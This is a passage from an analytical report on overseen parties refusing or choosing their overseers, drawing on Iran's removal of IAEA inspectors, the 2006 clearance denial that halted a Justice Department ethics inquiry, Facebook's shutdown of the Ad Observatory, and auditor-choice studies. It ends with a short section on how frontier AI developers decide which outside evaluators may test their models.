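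Most likely, Western pressure prompted most of the refusals, and nationality largely decided which inspectors Iran removed in 2007 and 2023. Iran may also have seen the loss of expertise as an advantage. The motive made little difference to the IAEA, which lost an enrichment expert's work at the plant whether Iran removed the expert for being French or for being thorough.

### Iran's case for refusing them

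The law favours Iran on whether it may refuse individual inspectors, as Grossi conceded. Iran can also argue that it left the agency with plenty of inspectors, since it accepted more than 150 in the period when it barred 38. According to OpEdNews (2007), IAEA sources told the German news agency dpa that other countries had also occasionally withdrawn inspectors' designations.

Iran's charge of partiality is harder to assess. The claim that inspectors have "politically oriented agendas" is too general for an outsider to check, while the claim of false reporting in 2010 concerned a specific document. There is no public evidence that the inspectors Iran removed were spies. But Iraq's experience gave Iran a reasonable basis for suspicion, because the agencies that used UNSCOM belonged to a government that was also hostile to Iran. Israel and the United States have since bombed Iranian nuclear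 sites in two wars, and any government would worry about who knows the layout of such sites.

This argument would justify refusing a particular inspector if Iran had specific information about that person. It gives less support for removing all inspectors of two nationalities. It also hardly explains why the removals tended to follow votes and statements in New York and Vienna, because an inspector who is a security risk is one before the Board criticises Iran as well as afterwards.

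### From refusing people to refusing access

Since June 2025 the dispute has been about whether inspectors can work in Iran at all. Israel attacked Iran that month, and the United States bombed enrichment sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran complained that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks. In September 2025 Iran agreed to resume cooperation, but the agreement did not cover the bombed sites.

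Inspectors returned for a while. By late February 2026 they had visited almost every undamaged facility at least once since the first war, Newsday reported. Iran nevertheless told the agency in a letter of 2 February that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the inspectors left once more. In June US Vice-President J.D. Vance said Iran would let them back. The next day Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans for them to visit the bombed sites, according to AFP's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect*.

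By September 2026 the agency had carried out only one inspection in more than six months, at the Bushehr power plant in June. That month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with the investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, its first referral of Iran in 20 years. Israel National News, citing Reuters, reported that 23 of the Board's 35 members voted in favour. Russia, China and Niger voted against, eight abstained, and one could not vote because it owed money. The agency had also lost track of uranium stocks, some enriched to 60%, at the bombed sites.

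In November, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. He has a point about the start of each interruption, since the inspectors left because of attacks on Iran. His argument is a weaker defence of the long refusal to let anybody see the bombed sites after the fighting stopped.

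Iran was excluding all inspectors from the bombed sites, whatever their nationality or skill, rather than vetoing individuals, so proposing a different inspector would not have opened Fordow. The Board made the referral because of an unresolved investigation, not to remedy the earlier removals, and it did not rule on whether Iran had abused its right to refuse people. That right will matter again if inspections resume, because working out what happened to the missing uranium would require enrichment experts like those Iran removed in 2023.

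### Refusals that stay private

Iraq and Iran are poor guides to how governments usually behave. Both were under international sanctions and in open conflict with the United States, and both had reasons to publicize their objections. A government that rejects an inspector over an old personal quarrel has no such reason. Fleming said in 2007 that the IAEA also keeps the details of such refusals confidential.

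This makes it impossible to estimate how often refusals target strict inspectors. Suppose governments refused 100 inspectors in a decade, and ten refusals became public because the agency protested. The agency is most likely to protest when it loses a good inspector, so all ten might involve experts even if most of the other 90 were harmless. The private refusals could also be worse than the public ones. A government that removed one excellent inspector every few years, always with a polite letter, would attract far less attention than Iran did.

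The public cases establish that a government can lawfully remove a large share of the most experienced inspectors assigned to its country, and that protests may not bring them back. They provide much less evidence about whether a refusal leads the remaining inspectors to soften their reports. Nobody has published a comparison of inspectors' findings in Iran before and after 2010 or 2023, and one would be hard to make because Iran's nuclear programme was changing at the same time.

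The IAEA could publish yearly counts of refusals by state, with the inspectors' nationality, field and years of experience, without naming anyone. These counts would show whether governments mostly refuse newcomers or experts. States might object that individuals could be identified where the numbers are small. Combining the figures for groups of states over five years would reduce that risk, but it would make it harder to spot a single government that kept refusing the best inspectors.

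## Investigators kept out by clearance and access decisions

An overseen party with no right to reject an overseer can still keep one out by withholding something the work requires, such as a security clearance, files or a website account. It can do this without criticising anybody or accepting a replacement. In 2006 the White House stopped an ethics inquiry by refusing to give the investigators security clearances, and in 2021 Facebook shut out academics studying its political advertising.

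### The inquiry that closed for lack of clearances

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some international calls and emails without a court order. Justice Department lawyers advised that this was legal. By March 2004 some of their colleagues doubted that advice, and the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to recertify the programme. Bush's counsel, Alberto Gonzales, then visited the attorney general, John Ashcroft, in hospital and tried unsuccessfully to get his approval, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

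The *New York Times* revealed part of the programme in December 2005, when Gonzales was attorney general. The next month, members of Congress asked the department's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) to investigate the lawyers' role. OPR examines misconduct by the department's lawyers, so it was less independent than most overseers, but it was separate from the offices that had approved the surveillance. Its head, Marshall Jarrett, opened an inquiry and asked for clearances for himself and six staff. On 9 May 2006 he learned that he and his staff would not get the clearances, and he closed the inquiry the next day.

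The better evidence indicates that Bush refused access. Gonzales testified in July 2006 that the president decided who had access to the programme for non-operational purposes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Department of Justice Oversight* (2007), and a White House spokesman confirmed that Bush had made this decision. At first it was unclear who had refused. Dissenting members in the House Judiciary Committee's *House Report 109-528* (2006) could say only that it was either the NSA or the Justice Department, and JURIST's *DOJ reopens internal probe into domestic spying role* (2007) still blamed the NSA a year later.

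Gonzales's part is less clear. Infowarrior's *Bush Allows Clearances for N.S.A. Inquiry*, a mailing-list copy of a *New York Times* article, reported that the department later said he had recommended granting the clearances. But HuffPost reported that Gonzales kept advising Bush about the inquiry after learning that his own conduct would be central to it. The inquiry closed shortly after Jarrett told his superiors that he wanted to interview two senior lawyers who had clashed with Gonzales over the programme. Both accounts could be true, but even if Gonzales gave the right advice, he should not have been advising on whether an investigation into his own conduct went ahead.

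### The reason given and the people already cleared

Gonzales explained the refusal in a letter to the Senate committee's chairman, Arlen Specter. He wrote that Bush had decided to strictly limit non-operational access because every additional clearance increased the risk to national security, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Atty. Gen.: Bush blocked wiretap probe*.

Jarrett had already complained that the limit did not seem to apply to others. *Gonzales*, by Hendin and Lambidakis for CBS News, describes memos in which he wrote that a large team of lawyers and agents from the department's Criminal Division had quickly received clearances to investigate who had leaked the programme to the *New York Times*. Some lawyers in the Civil Division, which would defend the programme in court, also had clearances, as did the five private individuals on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight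 Board, which advised the president. Jarrett added that since OPR's creation in 1975, nobody had prevented it from pursuing an investigation, even when the work involved information classified at the highest levels.

Clearing seven more people might have added little risk of a leak. If 500 people already knew about the programme and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 39.4%, compared with 39.8% for 507 people. Gonzales was right that each clearance adds some risk, but the increase is small when so many people already know the secret. But investigators also write reports and question witnesses, which creates more ways for information to get out. The White House may also have worried that clearing one ethics office would make it harder to refuse the next body that asked.

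The White House also argued that OPR was the wrong body to investigate, because the attorney general already took part in a legal review of the programme every 45 days. That review was a weak substitute for an inquiry into whether the department's lawyers, possibly including the attorney general, had acted properly.

OPR reopened the inquiry in November 2007, days after Michael Mukasey became attorney general. Jarrett wrote to Maurice Hinchey, the congressman who had led the request, that his office had recently received the clearances, according to The New York Sun's *Justice Restarts Inquiry Into Spying Program*. The refusal had delayed the inquiry by about 18 months. By January 2007 the government had moved the surveillance from presidential orders to a court-supervised system, so there may have been less to protect when it cleared OPR. The later clearance therefore does not necessarily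 mean that the original security reason was never serious.

### Clearance and need to know

OPR would have had little chance in court. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny Thomas Egan a clearance. Egan had lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him the clearance because of past convictions and a drinking problem. The Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the agency responsible for the secrets must judge whether someone will keep them. The board could still check whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure.

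*Egan* was about an employee, not an investigator, but its reasoning makes judges reluctant to ask whether denying a clearance was wise. The Court did say that Congress could provide otherwise, and in *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012) a federal appeals court allowed an employee to sue if colleagues had retaliated against him by giving security officials information they knew to be false. An investigator would find this test hard to meet, because someone who wants to block an investigation can usually do so without lying.

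A clearance was also only one condition for access. Under the executive order in force in 2006, people could see classified information only if an agency had found them eligible, they had signed a nondisclosure agreement and they had a need to know. An authorised holder of the information decides whether someone needs it for a lawful government task. This sensibly limits what a spy with a clearance can betray, but the office under investigation may well hold the information and so decide whether the investigator needs it.

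The majority on the House Judiciary Committee defended the 2006 refusal partly on this ground. They argued that OPR investigates misconduct by lawyers, not whether a Defense Department programme is constitutional, so its staff arguably did not need to know about the programme. They added that the NSA's own inspector general was already reviewing it. The first argument has some force if OPR wanted to rule on the surveillance itself, but OPR could hardly judge whether legal advice met professional standards without reading it and knowing what it was about. As for the second, the NSA's inspector general oversaw the NSA, not the Justice Department's lawyers. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also later found that officials had previously refused to show the NSA the legal memorandums behind the programme.

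The dissenting members couldn't tell whether the White House had denied OPR a clearance in general or only access to this one programme. The difference matters to the investigators because only a general denial suggests doubts about their trustworthiness, but the inquiry failed in either case.

### Rules that require agency heads to tell Congress

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies in the United States. The Inspector General Act of 1978, as amended, gives the attorney general a limited power to stop the Justice Department's inspector general from carrying out or completing an investigation. The investigation must involve sensitive information, such as intelligence matters or the identity of confidential sources, and the attorney general must decide that stopping it is necessary to prevent disclosure of that information or serious harm to the national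 interest. The attorney general must then give the inspector general written reasons, and the inspector general has 30 days to send a copy to committees of Congress.

The secretary of defense has a similar power. If the secretary uses it, the inspector general informs Congress within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to explain the decision. Under a separate law, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency must send the reasons for such a decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

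Janet Reno, then attorney general, used the Justice Department provision in 1998. Her inspector general had finished a report on how the department had handled allegations linking cocaine dealers to the Contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force that the CIA had supported. Reno delayed its publication because of law-enforcement concerns, and the report came out about six months later. The rule worked as it should, because Reno had a specific reason and the delay ended when that reason no longer applied. But one case is weak evidence of whether the rule deters abuse, since an attorney general who wanted to obstruct an inspector general might prefer quieter methods.

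The rule did not protect OPR, because OPR is not an inspector general. Yet the same act makes OPR responsible for investigating allegations about Justice Department lawyers' legal advice, the kind of misconduct at issue here. Specter wrote to Gonzales on 10 May 2006 to ask why OPR had not received clearances, and got an answer more than two months later, on the eve of the July hearing.

Officials can also avoid a notice rule by not telling the inspector general that a programme exists. The NSA's inspector general got access to the surveillance programme only in August 2002, ten months after it began. The NSA's general counsel at the time said that Bush would not allow it earlier. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, thought it would have been inappropriate to clear the inspector general before operations had settled down, but later had to press the White House to agree. Hayden's explanation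 may be honest, but mistakes are probably most likely in the first months of a secret programme.

Congress may do nothing even when it learns of a refusal. In June 2006, the House Judiciary Committee voted against a resolution requesting documents about the OPR decision, partly because they might contain sensitive material. Congress eventually ordered several inspectors general to review the surveillance programme. The Justice Department's inspector general interviewed about 80 people for his review, but Ashcroft and John Yoo, who wrote the early legal opinions, declined to take part. The inspector general's office said such refusals hampered its work on how officials arrived at the original legal rationale.

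### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Companies can control access without any security law. New York University's Ad Observatory, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation for showing them. Facebook publishes its own archive of political ads, but ads collected by volunteers can reveal some that the archive missed. The researchers had no official role but did much of what an outside auditor would do.

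Facebook told them in October 2020 to stop collecting data. On 3 August 2021 it disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its research tools. Facebook said the extension collected data about users who had not consented, and that the company had acted in line with the privacy programme required by an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

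Facebook had good reason to be careful about researchers. The order followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic used an app to collect data on as many as 87 million people, most of whom had never installed it, and passed the data to a political consultancy. Facebook had paid a $5 billion penalty. A company in that position might well cut off anyone who copied data from its pages without permission.

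Edelson replied that the people whose information the extension collected were advertisers, whose names were already public. She said Facebook was using privacy as a pretext to silence the group because its work drew attention to problems on the platform. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it, and said the extension did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

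Two days after the shutdown, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He complained that Facebook had cited the order publicly without telling the agency first. By then Facebook had acknowledged that the order did not require it to disable the accounts. Levine said it was not the FTC's role to settle individual disputes, but he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext.

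### Testing whether a reason is a pretext

Outsiders can rarely prove why an overseen party refused access, but they can check whether its stated reason fits how it treated other people who posed a similar risk. The White House had cleared a large team to find the leaker, as well as lawyers who would defend the programme, so a limit on numbers can't be the whole explanation. A defender could reply that those people, unlike OPR, were protecting the programme. The decision to clear the oversight board is harder to reconcile with the refusal, because the board's job was also to scrutinise, although its members served at the president's pleasure and OPR was looking for misconduct.

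Facebook does better on this test. In October 2020 it had sued BrandTotal, a marketing company that also collected advertising data through browser extensions, so it didn't enforce its rules only against critics. The best comparison is with people who handle the same information but have no reason to criticise the overseen party. If Facebook had shut out ten research groups, it would have treated researchers equally but could still have been trying to avoid scrutiny.

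Unequal treatment can also come from a sincere reading of the law. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General later complained that OPR received grand jury and wiretap material without objection while the inspector general had to use a separate process. The department's lawyers believed the law restricted what the inspector general could see. Congress settled the matter in 2016 by giving inspectors general a broader right to records.

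Another test is whether someone outside the overseen party has examined the reason and the evidence for it. The FTC could do this for Facebook because the company had relied on the FTC's own order, and Mozilla could do it because it could read the code. Nobody comparable reviewed Bush's decision at the time, and Iran's charge that inspectors had political agendas was just as hard to check. A reviewer doesn't have to be a court or publish the secret. A judge or intelligence committee member who already had access to the surveillance programme could have heard the White House's concerns in private and said whether they justified keeping OPR out. The reviewer would need the power to see the evidence, because it is easy to assert that a risk exists.

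A narrower restriction might also have dealt with the risk. Government Executive's *Investigators denied clearances for probe of eavesdropping program* (2006) cited two senior officials who said that OPR wanted only material the Justice Department already had. The White House could have cleared three investigators instead of seven, kept the legal memorandums in a secure room and withheld technical details of how the NSA intercepted calls. In a May letter to Gonzales from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2006), Specter also pointed out that OPR reported to the attorney general, who could supervise sensitive work. That was a poor safeguard in this case because Gonzales might have been supervising an inquiry into himself, but a senior official with no part in the programme could have supervised it instead.

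Facebook could have asked the researchers to change what the extension collected, or paid for an independent audit of the code. It did offer them alternative data on how advertisers had targeted more than a million political ads before the 2020 election. This would have protected users' privacy, but because the data came from Facebook, the researchers could not have used it to find political ads the company had failed to identify. An offer of narrower access is good evidence of an honest motive only if the overseer could still use that access to find the violation.

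## Experiments and statistical studies of inspected parties choosing their inspectors

Nobody knows what the enrichment experts Iran removed would have found if they had stayed, so cases like that can't show how much a refusal weakens an inspection. Researchers can estimate this better when a lottery, a legal timetable or a change in the law helps decide which overseer is assigned to which party. Most of their studies concern parties that hire or dismiss their overseers, which is a greater power than refusing one person.

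### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best controlled evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, each plant in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The written rules were fairly strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

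Many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported, because plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The three-year limit probably did little to help, because an auditor who had to leave one plant could use a reputation for leniency to find another.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

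1. A random draw decided which auditor the plant had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

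Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust in chimney gases, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported readings just below the limit, perhaps because these attracted less attention. Some 73% of their dust readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, 56% of repeat measurements were within the limit, 29 percentage points lower than the share in the auditors' reports.

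The new system cut that gap by 23 points, to about 5. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison, but adjusting for this lowered the estimated reduction only to 19 points. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with 39% of auditors' dust readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

Many audit firms worked under both systems (15 of 34 in the second year), so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. A smaller comparison that also accounted for true pollution found an effect in the same direction, but with less certainty. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from firms changing their behaviour, and little from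 stricter firms replacing lenient ones. This supports the idea that overseers soften their reports to keep their work, even if nobody refuses them. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when an overseen party removes a strict person. The comparison also doesn't follow individuals, since a firm may have sent different teams to different plants.

The plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's enforcement probably explains this pattern, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded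 ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The effect on pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11, though those readings appear genuine based on the plants' records. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

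### How much of the effect came from choice

The experiment by Duflo and colleagues changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and whether anyone checked the results, so it can't isolate the effect of choice. The sample was too small to test each change separately. The researchers also expected some of the changes to fail on their own. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of the work would still have had a reason to skip measurements, and repeat measurements would have had less influence on auditors if a lenient reputation still won them clients.

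Reported pollution was already higher under the new system in the first year, before accuracy pay began, so that pay can't explain the whole effect. Reported pollution then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped too, although its timing wasn't randomized. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where plants chose their auditors. A regulator that has to let companies choose their auditors might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy through rechecks, at least for something like pollution that a second person can measure a few days later.

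An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of letting inspected parties choose their inspectors. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied a 2011 law that stopped local politicians from choosing the auditors of their town's finances and introduced a random draw. The law was part of a larger austerity package. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the other measures took effect at once, but each town switched to the draw only when its current auditor's term expired. Vannutelli could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that still had an auditor chosen by the mayor, while the rest of the package applied to both.

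The draw broke the connections between auditors and mayors. Towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments improved, and the improvement lasted. Most of it came from a greater capacity to raise taxes. The effect was largest where auditors had been most at risk of siding with the mayor.

A healthier budget is only indirect evidence that an auditor was strict, since the auditor might also have helped the town by giving good advice. The reform replaced free choice with no choice, and a right to refuse one person lies between the two. Still, the study is good evidence that removing choice helps even without the repeat measurements and accuracy pay used in Gujarat.

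Vannutelli's study also gives some support to overseen parties that want a say in who audits them. The improvement was greater when the auditor had more expertise, and Vannutelli suggests there may be a trade-off between bias and information. A mayor may choose a friend, but may also know which auditor understands the town's accounts. This supports a right to object to an unqualified overseer more than a right to object without giving reasons.

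### How much inspectors differ

A veto over individuals matters only if inspectors differ in strictness. *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, 2011) examined this for the US Food and Drug Administration, using more than 14,000 inspections of about 3,700 manufacturing facilities over 14 years. The results depended partly on the inspector, and the differences between inspectors depended partly on their agency training. An inspectorate may therefore be able to protect itself against such a veto by training its weaker inspectors.

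Factory audits show which traits matter. Many brands pay outside auditors to check that their suppliers meet labour standards, and mistakes can be deadly. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations in these situations:

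- the team had less experience or less training;
- everyone on the team was a man;
- someone on the team had audited the factory before;
- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

A supplier can often learn an auditor's experience, training and sex from a name and a CV. With a veto, it could therefore get a milder team without knowing how strict each auditor had been. This makes refusal before a first visit more dangerous than it would be if overseen parties had to watch inspectors at work to judge them.

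However, a team that recorded fewer violations wasn't necessarily more lenient. It may have visited better factories, and nobody repeated the audits to find out what the teams had missed. Short and colleagues also cite research suggesting that new government inspectors can be nit-picking, while experienced ones let harmless breaches pass.

Evidence on repeat visits complicates the case against vetoes. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) studied Florida restaurant inspections between 2003 and 2010 and found that inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than repeat inspectors did on their second visit. The gap was larger when the previous inspector had visited more often. It arose partly because some inspectors were stricter than others and partly because new inspectors had fresher eyes.

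Refusing a familiar inspector could therefore backfire on the overseen party. The substitute may notice things the old inspector had stopped seeing, or be less friendly with the managers. This seems most likely in routine work that any trained inspector can do, such as inspecting a restaurant kitchen, which a newcomer can probably understand within an hour. At an enrichment plant, a new inspector may need years to learn what normal operation looks like.

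Differences between whole agencies can be larger. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) compared federal and state supervisors of the same American banks. The two take turns at intervals set by law, so neither the banks nor the supervisors choose who comes next. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly offset this by upgrading more often. Banks with more lenient state supervisors were also more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that the federal supervisors were right to worry about many of them.

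According to a 2013 draft of the study, state supervisors were milder because they cared more about the local economy and had different staff and financial resources. The draft found no support for the idea that they hoped for jobs in the industry. State regulators disputed some of the data. They also complained that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, as American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported. The concern is fair, but the pattern also appeared at state banks under the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which is separate from the Federal Reserve and made 65% of those banks' downgrades.

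There is also evidence that apparent leniency can be sensible. In *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, Kang and Silveira studied how California enforces its water pollution rules. Penalties for similar violations varied mostly because polluters' compliance costs differed, and less because regulators' preferences did. Removing regulators' discretion would have raised the cost of enforcement and reduced compliance among some polluters. But the study concerns how to punish known violations, so inspectors could still differ a lot in whether they find them.

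The harm a veto can do depends on how much inspectors differ. If half of a pool of inspectors finds 15% more violations than the other half, which is about the size of the restaurant gap, an overseen party that refused everyone in the stricter half would, by a rough calculation, reduce the average number found by about 7%. If the stricter half found twice as many, which is closer to the gap in bank downgrades, the reduction would be a third. A veto might therefore be a minor problem in restaurant inspection and a serious one in work that leaves more to judgement.

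### Whether companies get better opinions by changing auditors

"Opinion shopping" is a company's search for an auditor who will approve its accounts. It is hard to measure because companies in trouble are likely to get a bad opinion from any auditor. Several early studies compared opinions before and after a change of auditor, which can make shopping look useless even when it works. For example, if a struggling company has an 80% chance of a bad opinion from its current auditor and a 60% chance from a new one, it will probably get a bad opinion even after switching, although switching reduced the risk.

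Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated what audit opinion each British company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors. The results indicated that companies successfully shopped for favorable opinions.

The same method gave a similar result in the United States. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998. Those dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, which is consistent with companies reacting to signs of a bad opinion. If the estimate is right, about five in six dismissals had some other motive, so a dismissal on its own is weak evidence that a company was trying to escape scrutiny. The method's main weakness is that it has to predict the opinion a company would have received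 from the other auditor, which nobody can observe, and the prediction can miss facts that both the company and its auditors knew.

Later American studies mostly find that opinion shopping works. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes research on companies in financial distress, which also counted keeping a compliant auditor as shopping. According to the trade publication CFO, the research found that shopping benefited managers at the expense of auditors' independence and investors' interests. Counting refusals would miss cases where an overseen party uses its power to keep a lenient overseer rather than to remove a strict one.

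*Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* looks beyond audit opinions to companies' accounts. Companies often have to estimate figures such as how long a machine will last, and a generous estimate raises reported profit. After changing auditors, US companies changed their estimates in their own favour more often and by larger amounts. Companies that did this were also more likely to restate their accounts later, which suggests that the new auditors had accepted wrong figures rather than taken a different but reasonable view.

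### Replacing the individual auditor

A company can also keep its audit firm and try to get it to replace the partner in charge, which is much closer to a veto over one person. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) found that Chinese companies obtained better opinions this way.

Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied Lennox's method to an unusually long series of Spanish data. Companies got better opinions by changing audit firms, but there was no evidence that they did so by changing partners within a firm. Garcia Osma and colleagues suggest that the market features that encourage or prevent shopping may differ between firms and partners. One possible reason is that some firms hold all their partners to the same standard, so a client gains nothing by changing partners. If so, an inspectorate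 could weaken a veto by having colleagues review each inspector's conclusions before they become final.

American companies have an intermediate option, moving to another office of the same audit firm. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, found that between 2000 and 2017 companies avoided going-concern opinions, an auditor's warning that a company may not survive the coming year, by making such moves. *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, from the Smith School of Business, gives a more innocent explanation, that companies tended to move to larger offices with relevant expertise, and did so more to bring out better information than to hide bad news.

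Companies may receive fewer warnings after moving to new auditors because they escaped justified warnings or because the old office had misjudged them. In the first case, more of them should fail soon afterwards than would be expected from the new auditors' opinions, while in the second, most should survive. Similarly, when an overseen party refuses an inspector and says that the inspector was wrong, as Iran did in 2010, later evidence about the facility is a better test of that claim than a milder report from the substitute.

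### From choosing an auditor to refusing one person

The table ranks these results from most to least relevant to a right to refuse a named person.

| Evidence | Power of the overseen party | Relevance to refusing one person |
|---|---|---|
| Partner changes: Chen and colleagues in China, Garcia Osma and colleagues in Spain | Can press the audit firm to replace a partner | High, but the results conflict and the client pays the firm |
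| Jury strikes in 12 federal trials | Can refuse named people without giving reasons | Fairly high, but both sides have strikes and know little about the jurors |
| Municipal auditors: Vannutelli | Could choose the auditor before the reform | Moderate, because free choice is a much greater power |
| Pollution auditors: Duflo and colleagues | Hires, pays and can drop the auditor | Moderate for softened reports, low for the effect of removing someone |
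| Changes of audit firm: Lennox and others | Can dismiss the firm and choose another | Low for individuals, higher for a choice between organisations |
| Differences between inspectors: Short and colleagues and others | Mostly none over individuals | Shows only how much a veto could exploit |

A veto seems to do less harm than the power to choose an auditor, for two reasons. When a state refuses an inspector, the IAEA proposes the substitute, whereas a company that dismisses its auditor picks the next one. A refused inspector also keeps their IAEA salary, while an auditor in Gujarat who annoyed a plant could lose the fee, so the inspector has less reason to soften a report.

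Vetoing an inspector could do more damage than the audit results suggest. Most companies can choose from several competent auditors, and an audit covers much the same ground whoever does it. An inspectorate might have only three people who understand a certain process, and the veto would exclude one of them.

None of the studies in the table measures what happens when an overseen party can refuse one inspector and an independent body then chooses and pays the substitute. A regulator could test this with a version of the Gujarat experiment that assigns auditors at random to all the plants, lets half the plants refuse one auditor, and repeats some measurements at every plant. If plants mostly refused auditors whose earlier readings had been accurate, they would be using the veto to avoid strict auditing. If auditors reported less pollution at plants with a veto, even those that hadn't used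 it, the threat of refusal would be affecting their work.

Inspectorates that can't run an experiment could adapt the method of Zeisel and Diamond, who asked dismissed jurors how they would have voted. An inspectorate could show a refused inspector the records, photographs and measurements that the substitute brought back, and ask what the inspector would have concluded or followed up. The inspector would miss anything the substitute did not record, so the comparison would probably understate the loss caused by the refusal. A state that had refused the inspector for fear of spying would also have good reason to object to the inspector seeing its data.

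## How frontier AI developers admit outside evaluators

AI developers have more control over their evaluators than most of the overseen parties described so far. A state with a safeguards agreement must accept some inspectors, and a listed company must have an auditor. But around the end of September 2026, no law required developers to let outsiders test their models, according to NPR. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. Developers choose which organisations to admit, can often approve the individuals, and decide much of what those people may see and publish.

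### Which organisations get in

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has used outside testing since GPT-4 and describes outside teams applying their own methods to early versions of a model. Embedded evaluators can also follow a model through training and see how the developer uses it internally. Some evaluators argue that a check at the end of development misses problems that appear during training or internal use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

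Anthropic announced the first embedded arrangement in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing whether they follow human intentions, and testing their safeguards. Anthropic promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's but said many details were still being worked out. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

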